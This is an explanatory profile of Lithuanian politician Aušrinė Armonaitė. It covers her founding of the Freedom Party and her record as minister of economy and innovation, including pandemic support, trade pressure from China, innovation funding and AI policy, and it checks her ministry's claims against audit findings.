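# Aušrinė Armonaitė: political career, ministry and public views

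## How did Armonaitė enter politics, and why did she found a new party?

Aušrinė Armonaitė, born in Vilnius on 26 May 1989, is a Lithuanian liberal politician. She sat in the Seimas, Lithuania's parliament, from November 2016 to November 2024 and was Minister of Economy and Innovation from 11 December 2020 to 12 December 2024. She led the Freedom Party (Laisvės partija) from its founding on 1 June 2019 until November 2024. Paris IAS, a research institute that later hosted her, describes the party as progressive and social liberal. She gave up the leadership after an election in which the party's list fell just short of the share it needed for seats, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2024).

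### The Seimas and the liberals

Lithuanians elect the 141 members of the Seimas every four years, 71 from single-member constituencies and 70 from national party lists. ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, describes the rules in *Republic of Lithuania Parliamentary Elections 11 and 25 October 2020* (2021). A constituency candidate wins outright with more than half the votes if turnout is above 40 per cent. On a lower turnout, the winner needs the votes of at least a fifth of all registered voters. If no one wins outright, the top two candidates go to a second round. List seats are shared in proportion to each party's votes, and voters can mark up to five names on the list they choose. To win any list seats, a single party needs five per cent of the vote and a coalition needs seven. Many politicians stand in both a constituency and on a list. Anyone who wins both takes the constituency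 seat, and the list seat passes to a party colleague with fewer votes.

Armonaitė entered national politics in 2016 on the list of the Liberal Movement, the obvious party for a liberal with parliamentary ambitions for most of the 2010s. It was the only liberal party in the Seimas, according to LRT's *New liberal party founded in Lithuania* (2019), and it won 14 seats that year. The party was trying to show that it had dealt with corruption after its leader, Eligijus Masiulis, stepped down in May on suspicion of taking a bribe from a vice-president of the business group MG Baltic. It held an emergency congress in June, with Remigijus Šimašius, the mayor of Vilnius, as acting leader, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania* (2016).

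### From youth politics to parliament

She entered politics through youth organisations. According to the Seimas biography from her first term, she sat on Vilnius's youth affairs council (2009–2010), chaired the Lithuanian Liberal Youth (2010–2011), served on the board of the Lithuanian Youth Council (2010–2012) and worked as an expert on a Council of Europe review of youth policy in Greece (2011–2013). Most of this overlapped with her studies at Vilnius University's Institute of International Relations and Political Science, where she earned a bachelor's degree in political science in 2012 and a master's in public policy analysis in 2014. Her only job outside politics in these years was as an analyst at the Lithuanian Business Confederation, from 2013 to 2015. In 2015 she won a seat on Vilnius city council for the Liberal Movement, and the next year, at 27, she left the council for the Seimas.

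Her committee work in parliament was mostly on foreign and European affairs. She was deputy chair of the Committee on European Affairs from November 2016 to January 2019 and an ordinary member after that. She also sat on the Committee on Foreign Affairs until July 2019, when she moved to the Committee on Health Affairs. She spent the whole term on a commission for preventing suicide and violence. In September 2017 she became deputy chair of the Liberal parliamentary group, and by that autumn she was also a deputy chair of the party.

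The causes she talked about were more domestic than her committee work. In Lithuania Tribune's *Aušrinė Armonaitė* (2017), an interview from late that year, she named softer penalties for possessing and distributing light drugs, a cap on contributions to Sodra, the state social insurance fund, and a bill on assisted reproduction that her party had drafted with patients and medical staff. By her account, the governing Farmers and Greens Union would not let her colleague Viktorija Čmilytė (later Čmilytė-Nielsen) present the Liberals' agenda in the chamber. She opposed the government's budget because she thought it burdened the middle class, doctors and parents too much and farmers too little. She backed its increase in defence spending but wanted more for diplomats, whose work she thought had to come before any fighting. The Liberals held 13 or 14 of the 141 seats, so they could propose such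 bills but not pass them alone.

### Why she left the Liberal Movement

In September 2017, investigators named the Liberal Movement itself, as a legal entity, a suspect in bribery and trading in influence. The newspaper Anykšta reported allegations that Masiulis, acting in the party's interest, had accepted €106,000 in cash for decisions favourable to MG Baltic, and that a second member of parliament had accepted €8,700 disguised as support for an organisation that trained party members. The defendants denied all the allegations. The election commission nonetheless found gross breaches of campaign rules and withheld half a year of the party's state funding, almost €400,000.

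Three deputy chairs then resigned together and, in a statement that Lithuania Tribune reported, asked for leaders who would be "both self-critical and rallying others". Šimašius, who had by then been elected chairman, resigned after them. One of the three deputies, the MEP Petras Auštrevičius, wanted to dissolve the party and found a new one. The party council rejected the idea in November by 100 votes to 2.

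Both people who would found the Freedom Party eighteen months later opposed a break at this point. Šimašius told the council that liberals should not rename themselves and pretend to be different with the same people. Armonaitė, whom the press named as a possible leader, said in her interview that she did not expect a split in the party or its parliamentary group. This makes it unlikely that they were already planning the Freedom Party at the time of the scandal, and suggests that their position changed in 2018.

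That changed with a quarrel over the municipal elections of March 2019. Lithuanian law lets people who belong to no party, or who don't want to advertise their party, run for local office through an election committee, a civic list that stands outside the parties. Šimašius wanted to defend Vilnius that way. According to Lithuania Tribune's *Liberal Movement*, he argued that the party was short of money, poorly organised and distrusted by voters, so it should fight local elections locally and save itself for the European Parliament and 2020 Seimas elections. Eugenijus Gentvilas, who had taken over as chairman, called this a mistake and complained that nobody had shown him a long-term strategy. The board had formally decided to run under the party's name in all 60 municipalities, so a committee would be a competitor and would get neither support nor funds. The branches in Utena and Varėna also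 wanted committees, and the mayor of Klaipėda was considering one. The political scientist Rima Urbonaitė saw the appeal of a fresh start but warned that the committees could break up the party.

The Vilnius branch, which Armonaitė headed, went ahead with its committee, and the party suspended her and Šimašius. Both left at the start of November 2018. Her statement, quoted in Lithuania Tribune's *Armonaitė, Šimašius leave Lithuania’s Liberal Movement*, dealt mainly with the party's values and leadership, not municipal tactics. She said that liberalism had to be open to new things and respect diversity, and that party membership no longer allowed this. She accused the leadership of hunting for rivals among its own members and using party bureaucracy to weaken them. She also said that part of the parliamentary group still followed a line friendly to the governing Farmers and Greens.

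Gentvilas gave a narrower explanation. He told a council meeting in Kaunas that the Vilnius branch had split because it chose a committee over the party, Lithuania Tribune reported. He called the situation "complicated" but not a disaster, and said the Liberals would present themselves as the alternative to the government. He had also said he would look to cooperate with the Vilnius committee, but Armonaitė did not believe him and said that neither he nor the board had wanted to hear anything about it.

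The committee dispute is the best-documented cause, and both sides agree that it happened. The bribery case contributed indirectly. Armonaitė did not cite it in the statement, but it was largely responsible for the shortage of money and trust that made Šimašius want to run without the party's name. Her accusation about the Farmers and Greens is harder to assess. A year earlier she had pointed with some pride to the Liberals' support for the government's education reform as proof that they backed sensible bills whoever proposed them, so she cannot have objected to cooperation as such. Perhaps the group had moved closer to the government since then, or perhaps the cooperation she had once defended looked worse after the falling-out.

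### Founding the Freedom Party

Armonaitė announced a new party within weeks. According to Lithuania Tribune's *Aušrinė Armonaitė announces the formation of a new party*, she promised that it would emphasise education, not avoid human rights problems, and oppose a "policy of prohibitions and bans", which was a criticism of the government. She would not stand in the local elections because she was interested in national politics.

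Šimašius was more careful at first. He welcomed the idea but said he was not directly involved, and went back to campaigning for his committee, For a Vilnius We Are Proud Of. It won both the mayoralty and the council election in March 2019, which gave the new party a sitting mayor and a team that had just won without the Liberal Movement's name. The party had little presence outside Vilnius, and Šimašius acknowledged this at the founding congress when he said it could not represent "only a single, narrow region".

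Gentvilas tried to prevent the new party by proposing in February 2019 that the liberals reunite after the local elections. He also remarked that the efforts of Armonaitė and Šimašius had "not been very successful yet". Armonaitė replied that his offer only showed how far the Liberal Movement's ratings were falling (The Baltic Times, *Zuokas would respond to Gentvilas' invitation, Armonaite doesn't look back*, 2019).

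The founders chose the name in April. In LRT's *New liberal party to be founded in Lithuania* (2019), Armonaitė said the platform would be based on "liberal economics, openness, respect for every individual". The founding congress met in Vilnius on 1 June 2019 with more than 2,500 founding members, above the legal minimum of 2,000. She said most of them had never been in politics. The congress elected her chair and Šimašius her first deputy.

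The party's economic policies were conventionally liberal, with lower taxes and a looser labour code, but its social programme set it apart. The founders wanted respect for the rights of LGBT people, and legal recognition of same-sex partnerships became one of the party's main pledges. They also wanted to legalise cannabis for medical and recreational use and to treat drug users instead of prosecuting them. Accounts of the party usually describe this position with the milder term "decriminalisation". Education was a large part of the platform, which also included climate policy and support for the EU. Armonaitė continued for the time being to sit in parliament with the non-attached members, and that September she became their first deputy chair.

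### The 2020 election and the coalition

The new party took a risk by going against the usual advice. Successful newcomers in Lithuania had tended to appeal to the average voter and emphasise that they were new, but the average voter was conservative on the issues the Freedom Party had chosen. In a survey after the 2016 election, only 11 per cent of respondents supported partnerships for same-sex couples. The party also had to compete with another liberal party for votes. Polls in September 2020 put its support at between 3.3 and 6.1 per cent, so it was unclear whether it would reach the electoral threshold.

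On 11 October it won 107,093 list votes. That is 9.11 per cent of all ballots, the figure ODIHR gives and the basis on which Lithuania applies its threshold; leaving out invalid ballots makes it 9.45 per cent, and both numbers are in circulation. The Liberal Movement got 6.79 per cent of all ballots. The constituencies partly reversed that order:

| Party | List seats | Constituency seats | Total |
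| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Union | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Liberal Movement | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Freedom Party | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Armonaitė won one of the three constituency seats herself. She stood in a newly created constituency for Lithuanians living abroad, led the first round and won the second on 25 October with 53.15 per cent of the vote. About 43,500 people had registered to vote there, compared with an average of about 35,000 in constituencies in Lithuania. ODIHR criticised the gap because it made a vote cast abroad count for less.

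*Laisvės partijos fenomenas*, by the Vilnius University political scientist Ainė Ramonaitė (2021), gives the fullest explanation of the result, using a survey of 1,831 people from January and February 2021. When asked to say in their own words why they had chosen the party, 52 per cent of its voters mentioned its programme or values and 15 per cent its newness. For the Farmers and Greens in 2016, the figure for newness was 51 per cent. Only 3 per cent of Freedom Party voters mentioned its leader or other candidates, and cannabis came up twice. The small percentages are unreliable because only about 150 Freedom Party voters were surveyed and a quarter of them gave no reason, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the wide gap between values and newness.

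A quarter of the Freedom Party's voters had not voted in 2016, some because they had been too young. Another 22 per cent had backed the conservative Homeland Union and 19 per cent the Liberal Movement. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who voted for one of the six largest parties, 45 per cent chose the Freedom Party; among those over 75, the survey found none who did. Ramonaitė uses an existing term, "purifiers", for parties like this, which break away from an older party and claim to hold its ideology more faithfully. In her interpretation, the split brought together people who had been spread across several parties, although many had predicted that it would scatter liberal voters. Attitudes had also shifted. About a quarter of respondents now supported same-sex marriage, a stronger test of attitudes than the 2016 question, which asked about partnerships. She cautions that the change from face-to-face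 interviews to web and telephone may account for part of the rise. The seat totals fit her interpretation of the split, since the two liberal parties together won 24 seats, while the Liberal Movement had previously won 14.

Relations between the two had improved by then. Gentvilas was no longer chairman; Čmilytė-Nielsen had won the post in September 2019 by 744 votes to 187 (ALDE Party, *Liberal Movement in Lithuania elects new chair*, 2019). Between the two rounds of the election, the Freedom Party's board discussed which candidates from outside the party to support, and it backed Čmilytė-Nielsen in Vilnius's old town, according to minutes on the website of Laisvės partija (2024).

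The Homeland Union had come first but needed both liberal parties to form a majority. Together the three held 74 seats, three more than required. They signed a coalition agreement on 9 November 2020, with Ingrida Šimonytė as their candidate for prime minister, and the Freedom Party received three ministries. On 18 November, Šimonytė proposed Armonaitė as minister of the economy and innovation. Armonaitė took the oath on 11 December, aged 31. She replaced Rimantas Sinkevičius, who had run the ministry for less than six months (Ministry of the Economy and Innovation, *New Minister of the Economy and Innovation Aušrinė Armonaitė takes office*, 2020).

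## What did she do as minister of economy and innovation?

The Ministry of Economy and Innovation (EIMIN) handles business conditions, exports, foreign investment, innovation, tourism, public procurement and the management of state-owned companies. Much of its influence comes from EU money, since by its own description it administers most of the EU structural funds that support business, energy, research and tourism. Other ministries set taxes, run energy policy and conduct foreign policy, and the European Commission handles trade disputes for all EU members. Others therefore largely handled two of the three crises that Armonaitė later wrote about.

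Her first priority in December 2020 was to help businesses through the pandemic. She also promised to strengthen innovation, improve business supervision and digitisation, attract investment and expand exports. According to the ministry's *Minister Aušrinė Armonaitė's team comprising people with strong experience in business* (2020), she put vice-minister Vincas Jurgutis in charge of COVID-19 support and vice-minister Jovita Neliupšienė, a diplomat, in charge of investment and exports.

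In February 2025, two months after leaving office, she spent a writing residency at Paris IAS analysing how her ministry had dealt with COVID-19, Chinese trade pressure and the energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The result was *The End of "Normal Times" or a "New Normal"?* (2025). She argues that each crisis moved from shock and uncertainty to temporary measures to buy time, and then to long-term solutions. She also argues that each brought opportunities, which the government turned into achievements. The first two stages would fit almost any crisis that a government survives. The long-term solutions are the part of her account worth checking, including how much of them was her ministry's work.

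### Business support during COVID-19

Lithuania was in its second quarantine when she took office, three weeks before the end of 2020, and she inherited the previous government's system of support for businesses. In March 2020 that government had set aside €1,424.5 million to keep companies from running out of cash. The National Audit Office's *Even under a state of emergency, state budget funds must be used* (2021) found no serious breaches of the law in how the money was allocated, but it did find that subsidies meant for micro-enterprises, which have at most nine employees, were open to companies with very large revenues. The recipients in 2020 included 938 small companies, 113 medium ones and 10 large ones.

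In 2021 most of the aid was subsidies and deferred taxes and contributions, and the number of bankruptcies fell, according to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report 2021*. Temporary support is meant to prevent bankruptcies, although it can also keep companies in business that would have failed anyway.

In August 2021, the ministry opened a €40 million grant scheme for e-commerce, its clearest attempt at something more lasting. Micro, small and medium-sized companies could get €10,000 to €50,000 for online ordering and customer self-service systems, with grants covering up to 75 per cent of a project. Armonaitė said in *EUR 40 million of EU investment allocated to take business online* (2021) that digital businesses were stronger and more resilient to unexpected challenges.

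The scheme went badly. The auditors reported in *Audit of EU Structural Funds investments* (2025) that it had no adequate risk controls and that most of the websites were not worth what they had cost. The Innovation Agency, which by then administered the grants, declared more than €3.6 million ineligible and due for recovery. That is about 9 per cent of the budget, but the finding about quality applies to most of the websites. (The same audit's headline figure, €235 million misused, covers Lithuania's whole EU investment programme and not just this ministry.)

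At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, Armonaitė gave an example of an opportunity, saying that the pandemic had brought record growth in Lithuanian biotechnology, according to the ministry's *Europe needs to wake up and invest more in military industry* (2024). Worldwide demand for tests and laboratory supplies probably contributed more to that growth than the ministry did.

### The National Certificate

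Her ministry also designed the most disputed measure of the pandemic. In April 2021, when only priority groups could get vaccinated, it proposed a National Certificate that would let people with a low risk of spreading the virus return to restricted activities. The government approved the idea on 5 May and launched the certificate on 24 May. Lithuanians called it the *galimybių pasas*, or "opportunity passport". As LRT explained in *Lithuania's 'opportunity passport'* (2021), people qualified if they were fully vaccinated, had tested positive within the past 210 days or negative within the past 48 hours. A positive antibody test was valid for 60 days.

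At first the certificate let holders do things that the quarantine otherwise prohibited, without restricting anyone else further. The quarantine ended on 30 June, but from 13 September the government allowed businesses to provide in-person services and hold events only for certificate holders, with exceptions for food shops and for minor repairs that took no more than 15 minutes of contact, according to Rödl & Partner's *New covid pass in Lithuania* (2021). People who had not been vaccinated or recently had COVID-19 now needed repeated tests to eat in a restaurant.

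Most opposition was to this second version. About 5,000 people protested outside the Seimas on 10 August, while the government was preparing the new rules. Some called the rules discrimination and a few compared them to the Nazi persecution of Jews. LRT (2021) reported that a beauty worker at the rally objected to "the segregation of people" and said vaccination should be a free choice. Part of the crowd stayed into the night, surrounded the building and threw stones at a vehicle leaving it, according to LRT's *Protesters clash with police as rally outside Lithuanian parliament turns violent* (2021). In October, 36 opposition members of parliament challenged the certificate in the Constitutional Court. President Gitanas Nausėda received a petition to do the same but only asked the court to hurry, according to LRT's *Despite petition, Lithuanian president will not turn to court over Covid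 pass* (2021).

In a letter to the court, reported by Alkas.lt (2023), some scientists argued that the certificate could have given holders a false sense of security, so that they stopped keeping their distance or avoiding crowds. They also argued that the rules could have delayed seriously ill people's access to treatment and so contributed to excess deaths.

The government suspended the certificate from 5 February 2022, during the Omicron wave, and the court dropped the opposition's case a few days later. The court ruled on the substance in October 2023, after judges in Vilnius and Kaunas referred two criminal cases about breaches of the rules. According to Covid and Constitutionalism, a database of pandemic rulings, it found that the restrictions were necessary and proportionate given the scientific knowledge of the time, and that the government could impose them by resolution, without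 a law.

Prime Minister Šimonytė said that the certificate had kept businesses open, encouraged vaccination and prevented another lockdown. According to the government's *National Certificate (Covid passport) suspended* (2022), more than 2 million people had downloaded it at least once, in a country of about 2.8 million. Lithuania avoided a third quarantine, but the vaccines would have helped with that anyway, and their effect is hard to separate from the certificate's because one of its purposes was to get people vaccinated. The certificate belongs with the temporary measures in Armonaitė's scheme, and it was fairly successful if the aim was to reopen businesses in the early summer of 2021.

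### China's trade pressure

The dispute with China began with foreign policy. The coalition agreement had promised support for people fighting for freedom, from Belarus to Taiwan, and the government let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius. Taiwan's offices elsewhere in Europe use the name "Taipei", which avoids suggesting that Taiwan is a separate country, but the Vilnius office used "Taiwanese". China, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory, recalled its ambassador over the planned office. After the office opened on 18 November 2021, China reduced relations to the level of a chargé d'affaires, and in December Lithuania closed its embassy in Beijing.

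At the same time, in early December, Lithuanian exporters found they could not clear goods through Chinese customs because their country had disappeared from the electronic system. China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, although it denied imposing any sanctions. Lithuanian exports to China fell 80 per cent in the first ten months of 2022 compared with a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data cited by the European Commission.

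China had been buying only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, so the country could absorb the direct loss. The pressure on multinationals was more dangerous because many Lithuanian factories supply German manufacturers that sell to China. In January 2022 the German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned that some German-owned plants in Lithuania might have to close.

The ministry had started looking for alternatives before the customs blockade began. Its news releases from October and November 2021 cover a Taiwanese trade delegation, which Armonaitė said opened up "many new opportunities", and a memorandum with the US Export-Import Bank on diversifying supply chains. In April 2022 the European Commission approved a €130 million scheme of subsidised loans as short-term relief for companies affected by the blockade. Lithuania opened its own trade office in Taipei that year. Taiwan announced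 a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme, but these figures are the amounts offered and don't show how much Lithuanian companies received.

The EU took China to the World Trade Organization in January 2022 and asked for a panel of judges that December. It suspended the case in January 2024, and a year later the panel's authority lapsed under the organization's rules without a ruling on whether China had broken them.

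Critics thought the government had provoked an avoidable fight. Nausėda said in January 2022 that the mistake was the office's name, chosen without his agreement, rather than the office itself. This was mainly a criticism of the prime minister and the foreign ministry. Armonaitė did not run foreign policy, but she led one of the three parties that had agreed on it, and she promoted the economic benefits of closer ties with Taiwan. Her account of the crisis is strongest on diversification, since Lithuania got through the blockade without serious damage to the wider economy. But that was much easier because Lithuania depended little on China, which was not her doing.

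### Energy prices

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up energy prices that were already rising, and by the autumn annual inflation in Lithuania was above 20 per cent. The government responded by paying part of households' electricity bills and, from late 2022, part of the bills of companies whose prices exceeded a set level. The EU had loosened its state aid rules to allow such aid.

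The ministry's summary of her term, *A. Armonaitė on the work of this term* (2024), gives no total for energy aid, so it does not show how much of the cost went to companies. It lists €463.2 million in loans, guarantees and venture capital for 11,700 companies over four years, an average of just under €40,000 each. That total covers business finance in general, so it does not measure the cost of the energy crisis.

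As a long-term solution, Lithuania stopped importing Russian gas in April 2022, which it could do because it had opened a liquefied gas terminal in Klaipėda in 2014. It then expanded solar and wind power quickly, helped by equipment that had become cheaper and easier to get. Her ministry's role was to support companies. It expected EU funds to finance more than 1,900 projects between 2021 and 2027, worth €483 million, with a focus on innovation, renewable energy and cutting industrial emissions. The three stages in her essay describe this crisis well, but the energy ministry and earlier governments did most of the work in the last stage.

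### The €1 billion plan and the Innovation Agency

Armonaitė said one of her term's key achievements was the €1 billion investment plan to help companies innovate, digitise and reduce their environmental impact. By 10 January 2024 the ministry had signed contracts committing more than €586 million to projects, according to its news releases. The companies had not necessarily spent that money by then, and the figure does not measure whether the projects worked.

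The best independent evidence is the National Audit Office's *System for Promoting Business Innovation* (2026), which covers 2022 to mid-2025. It found that only half of the combined €3.02 billion budget for 174 funding measures had been used. These measures extend beyond her €1 billion plan and include some run by other institutions, and the audit period ends six months after her departure. Some of the EU programmes were still open, so part of the unused money could still reach companies.

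The auditors criticised how ministries designed the measures. Of the 28 they examined closely, only six were based on an analysis of what businesses needed and clearly linked the problem, the funding and the intended result. In 15 of the 28, less than 90 per cent of the money was taken up, which the auditors blamed on overly strict requirements and measures that were too specific. They also found that funding favoured the late stages of innovation, with €1.83 billion for developing and exporting existing products, compared with €491 million for prototypes and €206.7 million for research.

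Armonaitė had made innovation a priority as minister, but business spending on research and development fell from 0.53 per cent of GDP in 2022 to 0.43 per cent in 2024. The national target for 2030 is 1.3 per cent. High inflation lowered the percentage by raising GDP in money terms. The auditors also note that official statistics miss some sources of information on companies with research funding, so the real figure may be higher. Even allowing for both factors, the share did not rise by the large amount the target requires.

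Lithuania looks better in innovation rankings. The ministry announced in July 2024 that the country had its best result ever in the European Innovation Scoreboard, and the auditors record that it rose from 40th place in the Global Innovation Index in 2018 to 33rd in 2025. These rankings combine many indicators, so a country can move up while its companies spend less on research.

Armonaitė's main institutional reform was the Innovation Agency. Companies had previously dealt with several bodies. In 2022 the ministry formed the agency by merging two of them, the export promoter Versli Lietuva and the Lithuanian Business Support Agency, and adding the innovation work of a third. Kooperation international's *Innovation Agency Lithuania* describes plans for more than 300 staff and offices in 13 cities. By the end of her term, the ministry estimated that over 40,000 clients had benefited, but it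 did not explain what counted as a benefit.

The merger partly worked. The National Audit Office found that the agency actively advised businesses and took an average of 24 days to decide whether a company's activities counted as research, within the 60-day limit. But several other institutions still handed out innovation money, and companies had to look for it in six places. The official guide listed only two of the 15 funding calls that the auditors checked, and one of those listings was inaccurate.

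A programme that paired universities with businesses to work on national "missions" has done worse. The ministry signed the agreement in January 2024 and listed the €77.7 million programme among its results. By the end of 2025, the programme had met none of its nine targets, and work on six had not begun. Her successors ran the ministry for half of those two years. The auditors blamed the lack of progress on procurement, construction delays and design changes, and warned that Lithuania could lose up to €76.7 million in EU payments.

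In July 2026 the ministry accepted the audit's assessment and said a new economic plan was already addressing the problems. The minister by then, Edvinas Grikšas, belonged to a later government and had little reason to defend the old system.

### Foreign investment and the Green Corridor

The ministry's final summary has two totals for investment. They measure different things, and it would be a mistake to add them together:

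| Ministry's total, December 2024 | Number | Jobs expected | Investment | Investment per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign investors' projects | nearly 200 | over 15,000 | €755 million | about €50,000 |
| Green Corridor contracts | 17 | over 4,600 | over €1.5 billion | about €326,000 |

The last column is one ministry figure divided by another. It helps explain why 17 contracts could be worth twice as much as nearly 200 projects. Many of those projects are offices and service centres, which need people more than machinery. The ministry's examples include the software companies EPAM and Palantir, the consultancy Accenture, Commerzbank, manufacturers such as Pon.Bike, and Ryanair's aircraft repair base near Kaunas.

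The Green Corridor is for large investments, mostly in manufacturing. Both Lithuanian and foreign companies can use it, so a foreign-owned factory could be counted in both totals. An investor who commits to investing at least €20 million and creating 150 jobs, or €30 million and 200 jobs in Vilnius, gets faster procedures and can pay no corporate income tax for up to 20 years. The tax break took effect in January 2021, weeks after Armonaitė became minister, so her predecessors deserve some of the credit.

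Both are also forecasts. The ministry wrote that the projects "will create" these jobs, but some investors will hire fewer people than they promised, or hire them years later. The result was respectable but slightly behind the government's own goal. In April 2021 the ministry announced that Invest Lithuania, the state investment agency, aimed to attract projects with more than 20,000 jobs in five years. At an even pace, that would have meant 16,000 after four.

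Central bank statistics on foreign direct investment cannot be used to confirm the €755 million, because they include all cross-border investment in companies, including takeovers and profits that foreign owners leave in their Lithuanian businesses. Checking the figure properly would mean tracking the individual projects and counting their employees. The ministry also estimated that international companies in the regions paid 51 per cent higher salaries, but did not say what it was comparing them with.

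The ministry's start-up figures have a similar problem. It counted more than 1,000 start-ups, worth €13.7 billion. The auditors found that the number grew from 1,088 in 2022 to 1,230 in 2025, but that the Innovation Agency's statistics included companies more than ten years old, which no longer meet the legal definition of a start-up.

### Defence industry

Defence became a larger part of her work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and this work best supports her view that a crisis can bring opportunities. The ministry removed some restrictions on arms production, lifted limits on defence businesses in free economic zones and cut the planning and construction procedures for large security projects to six months. It also had an action plan worth almost €37 million for the industry.

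The most prominent result was an agreement with the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall to build an artillery ammunition factory. In July 2024 the project received special status for ensuring defence needs. The ministry was negotiating in unusually good conditions, because Lithuania, on NATO's eastern border, had strong reasons to want its own supply of shells, and Rheinmetall was expanding across Europe to meet demand from the war. The ministry still had to find a way to get a large factory approved quickly. Production had not started when Armonaitė left office.

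Support for smaller companies was more modest. By December 2024, MILInvest, a €13.5 million venture capital fund that the ministry launched in 2023, had helped to put €1.7 million into eight start-ups working on technologies including lasers, drones and mine detection. The ministry also created "defence innovation vouchers", which paid for research on problems that the armed forces wanted solved. Companies applied for more money than was available, so there was a second call. But the National Audit Office examined ten of the projects, which had received €279,800 in total, and found that nobody had assessed whether the finished products had the features that had earned their applications points. The Innovation Agency had checked the paperwork without visiting the companies.

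## What did she do and say about artificial intelligence and EU technology rules?

Armonaitė made most of her public statements about artificial intelligence in her last year in office. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, became law that summer, and every member state had to decide who would enforce it. Her ministry worked out the arrangements for Lithuania, and she presented them mainly as a way to help companies.

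### Her public statements

She gave her fullest statement in the ministry's *Lithuania aims to become the most favourable country*, published on 29 July 2024. She said Lithuania could become a centre for AI innovation, as it already was for fintech and cybersecurity, and that "our goal is to create the most favourable environment" for companies that develop it. In November, when the government approved her bill on enforcing the Act, she talked about its AI sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems and get legal and technical advice before selling them. She said in the ministry's *Lithuania accelerates development of artificial intelligence by creating a "sandbox"* that AI had huge potential for the economy and that the sandbox meant "consumers can be sure that AI products meet all safety requirements".

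That promise to consumers was overstated. Companies choose whether to use a sandbox, and most AI products fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Even within that category, the Act lets the makers of many systems, including those for hiring and education, check their own compliance. Outside certification is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed it, such as certain medical devices.

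Her comments on technology companies were friendly. In October 2023 she was due to meet Levente Juhasz, Google's head of policy for Lithuania, to discuss AI, security and innovation in the public sector. The ministry's *A. Armonaitė discusses innovation in Lithuania's public sector with Google representatives* (2023) quoted her as saying that "we need to maintain continuous cooperation with companies such as Google". She didn't mention that a month earlier the EU had named Google's parent company a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their users and competitors. The ministry published the announcement before the meeting, so it doesn't report an outcome.

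In June 2024, Vilnius hosted EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, with the theme of balancing innovation and regulation. EuroDIG (2024) listed Armonaitė as a keynote speaker, and the conference programme scheduled her for the opening session. But the automated transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening of the EuroDIG2024 and Baltic Domain Days* (2024) contains no speech by her, though it includes Prime Minister Šimonytė's call for regulation of global social networks that would protect freedom of expression and innovation. Armonaitė may have spoken at another point or not at all.

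Armonaitė's statements on the AI Act deal with applying it in Lithuania. They don't show what she argued in meetings of EU ministers, or whether she would have preferred looser rules. In her known statements, she also doesn't discuss AI alignment (whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), loss of human control over AI, or catastrophic risk. This doesn't mean she dismissed those dangers, since an economy minister would be unlikely to discuss them in news releases. She also spoke about technology in an interview for TaiwanPlus' *Innovative Minds With Audrey Tang*, a podcast by Taiwan's digital minister at the time. Her 2026 remarks on technology were about social media and data security.

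The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on protecting people's rights from AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ewelina Dobrowolska, Lithuania's justice minister and Armonaitė's Freedom Party colleague, presented it, so it is not part of Armonaitė's own record.

### The AI strategy and the money

Armonaitė inherited an AI strategy that the ministry had published in 2019. It began as a project of Kurk Lietuvai, a government programme that sends professionals into ministries for a few months at a time. According to Kurk Lietuvai's *Dirbtinio intelekto (DI) strategija ir įgyvendinimas*, only slightly more than 15 Lithuanian companies and three start-ups were using AI to create their products when the project started in 2018. Lithuania was the second EU country to write such a strategy, but the government never formally adopted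 it.

Her ministry added an AI action plan for 2023–2026 after consultations with companies and researchers in 2022. According to Liubinavičė and Žemaitytė's *Lietuvos dirbtinio intelekto technologijų plėtros veiksmų planas 2023-2026 m.*, 4 per cent of Lithuanian companies used AI, half the EU average, and the country ranked below Estonia and Poland in an international AI index. The plan aimed to prepare the way for a "breakthrough" in developing and using AI by improving the supply of data, computing power and skilled people, getting companies and public institutions to use AI, and supporting more advanced research and products.

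Many of the targets were small for a breakthrough. Ten companies a year would get extra money for computing power, and one grant scheme aimed to install ten AI systems in different companies. An apprenticeship programme modelled on Singapore's would take about 20 people at a time. The most ambitious target was for 80 per cent of public institutions with more than 100 employees to assess whether they were ready to use AI by the end of 2026.

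In the plan, Liubinavičė and Žemaitytė warned that people might resist AI if they lacked information about how it works and how institutions manage its risks. They proposed an information campaign, and one of its targets was steadily growing public support for AI. They also proposed a study of places where specialists could test AI systems for safety, reliability and discrimination before public institutions used them.

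In July 2024 the ministry listed several sums for AI. Later figures come from its own page on AI, last updated in September 2025, and from the National Audit Office's *Management of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2025):

| Purpose | Amount | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups using AI, blockchain or robotic process automation | €15 million | Call for applications opened in 2023 |
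| Digital public services, some using AI | €110 million | Funding available in July 2024 |
| Lithuanian language data | €35 million | Plan in July 2024 |
| Lithuanian language data | €42.35 million | Earmarked for 2021–2030 |
| Lithuanian language data | €29.61 million | Allocated to projects by early 2025 |
| AI development by small and medium-sized companies | €48 million | Earmarked by September 2025 |

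None of these figures shows money actually spent. The first two rows also cover technologies other than AI, and the €48 million may overlap with the €15 million, so adding the rows would overstate how much Lithuania put into AI.

The language data is the easiest to justify as public spending. AI systems need large amounts of text and speech to work well in a language, and companies have little reason to collect it for a language with about three million speakers. The auditors found that the conditions for this work were in place but that it was going too slowly. Projects began only in 2024, which delayed the data by a year, to 2026. In early 2025, five of the 16 proposed projects still had no signed contract. By that September all 16 were under way, and the ministry said they had €26 million in funding and would produce 23 free datasets.

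The share of Lithuanian companies using AI rose from 4.9 per cent in 2023 to 8.8 per cent in 2024, according to the same ministry page. Her ministry's support may have helped, but companies in many countries were also starting to use ChatGPT and similar products at the time.

### AI in public institutions

The National Audit Office's report is a good outside check because it mainly covers 2021 to 2024, almost exactly her time as minister. The auditors surveyed 163 public institutions and looked more closely at 22 that were carrying out AI projects. They concluded that public institutions could not yet manage AI effectively.

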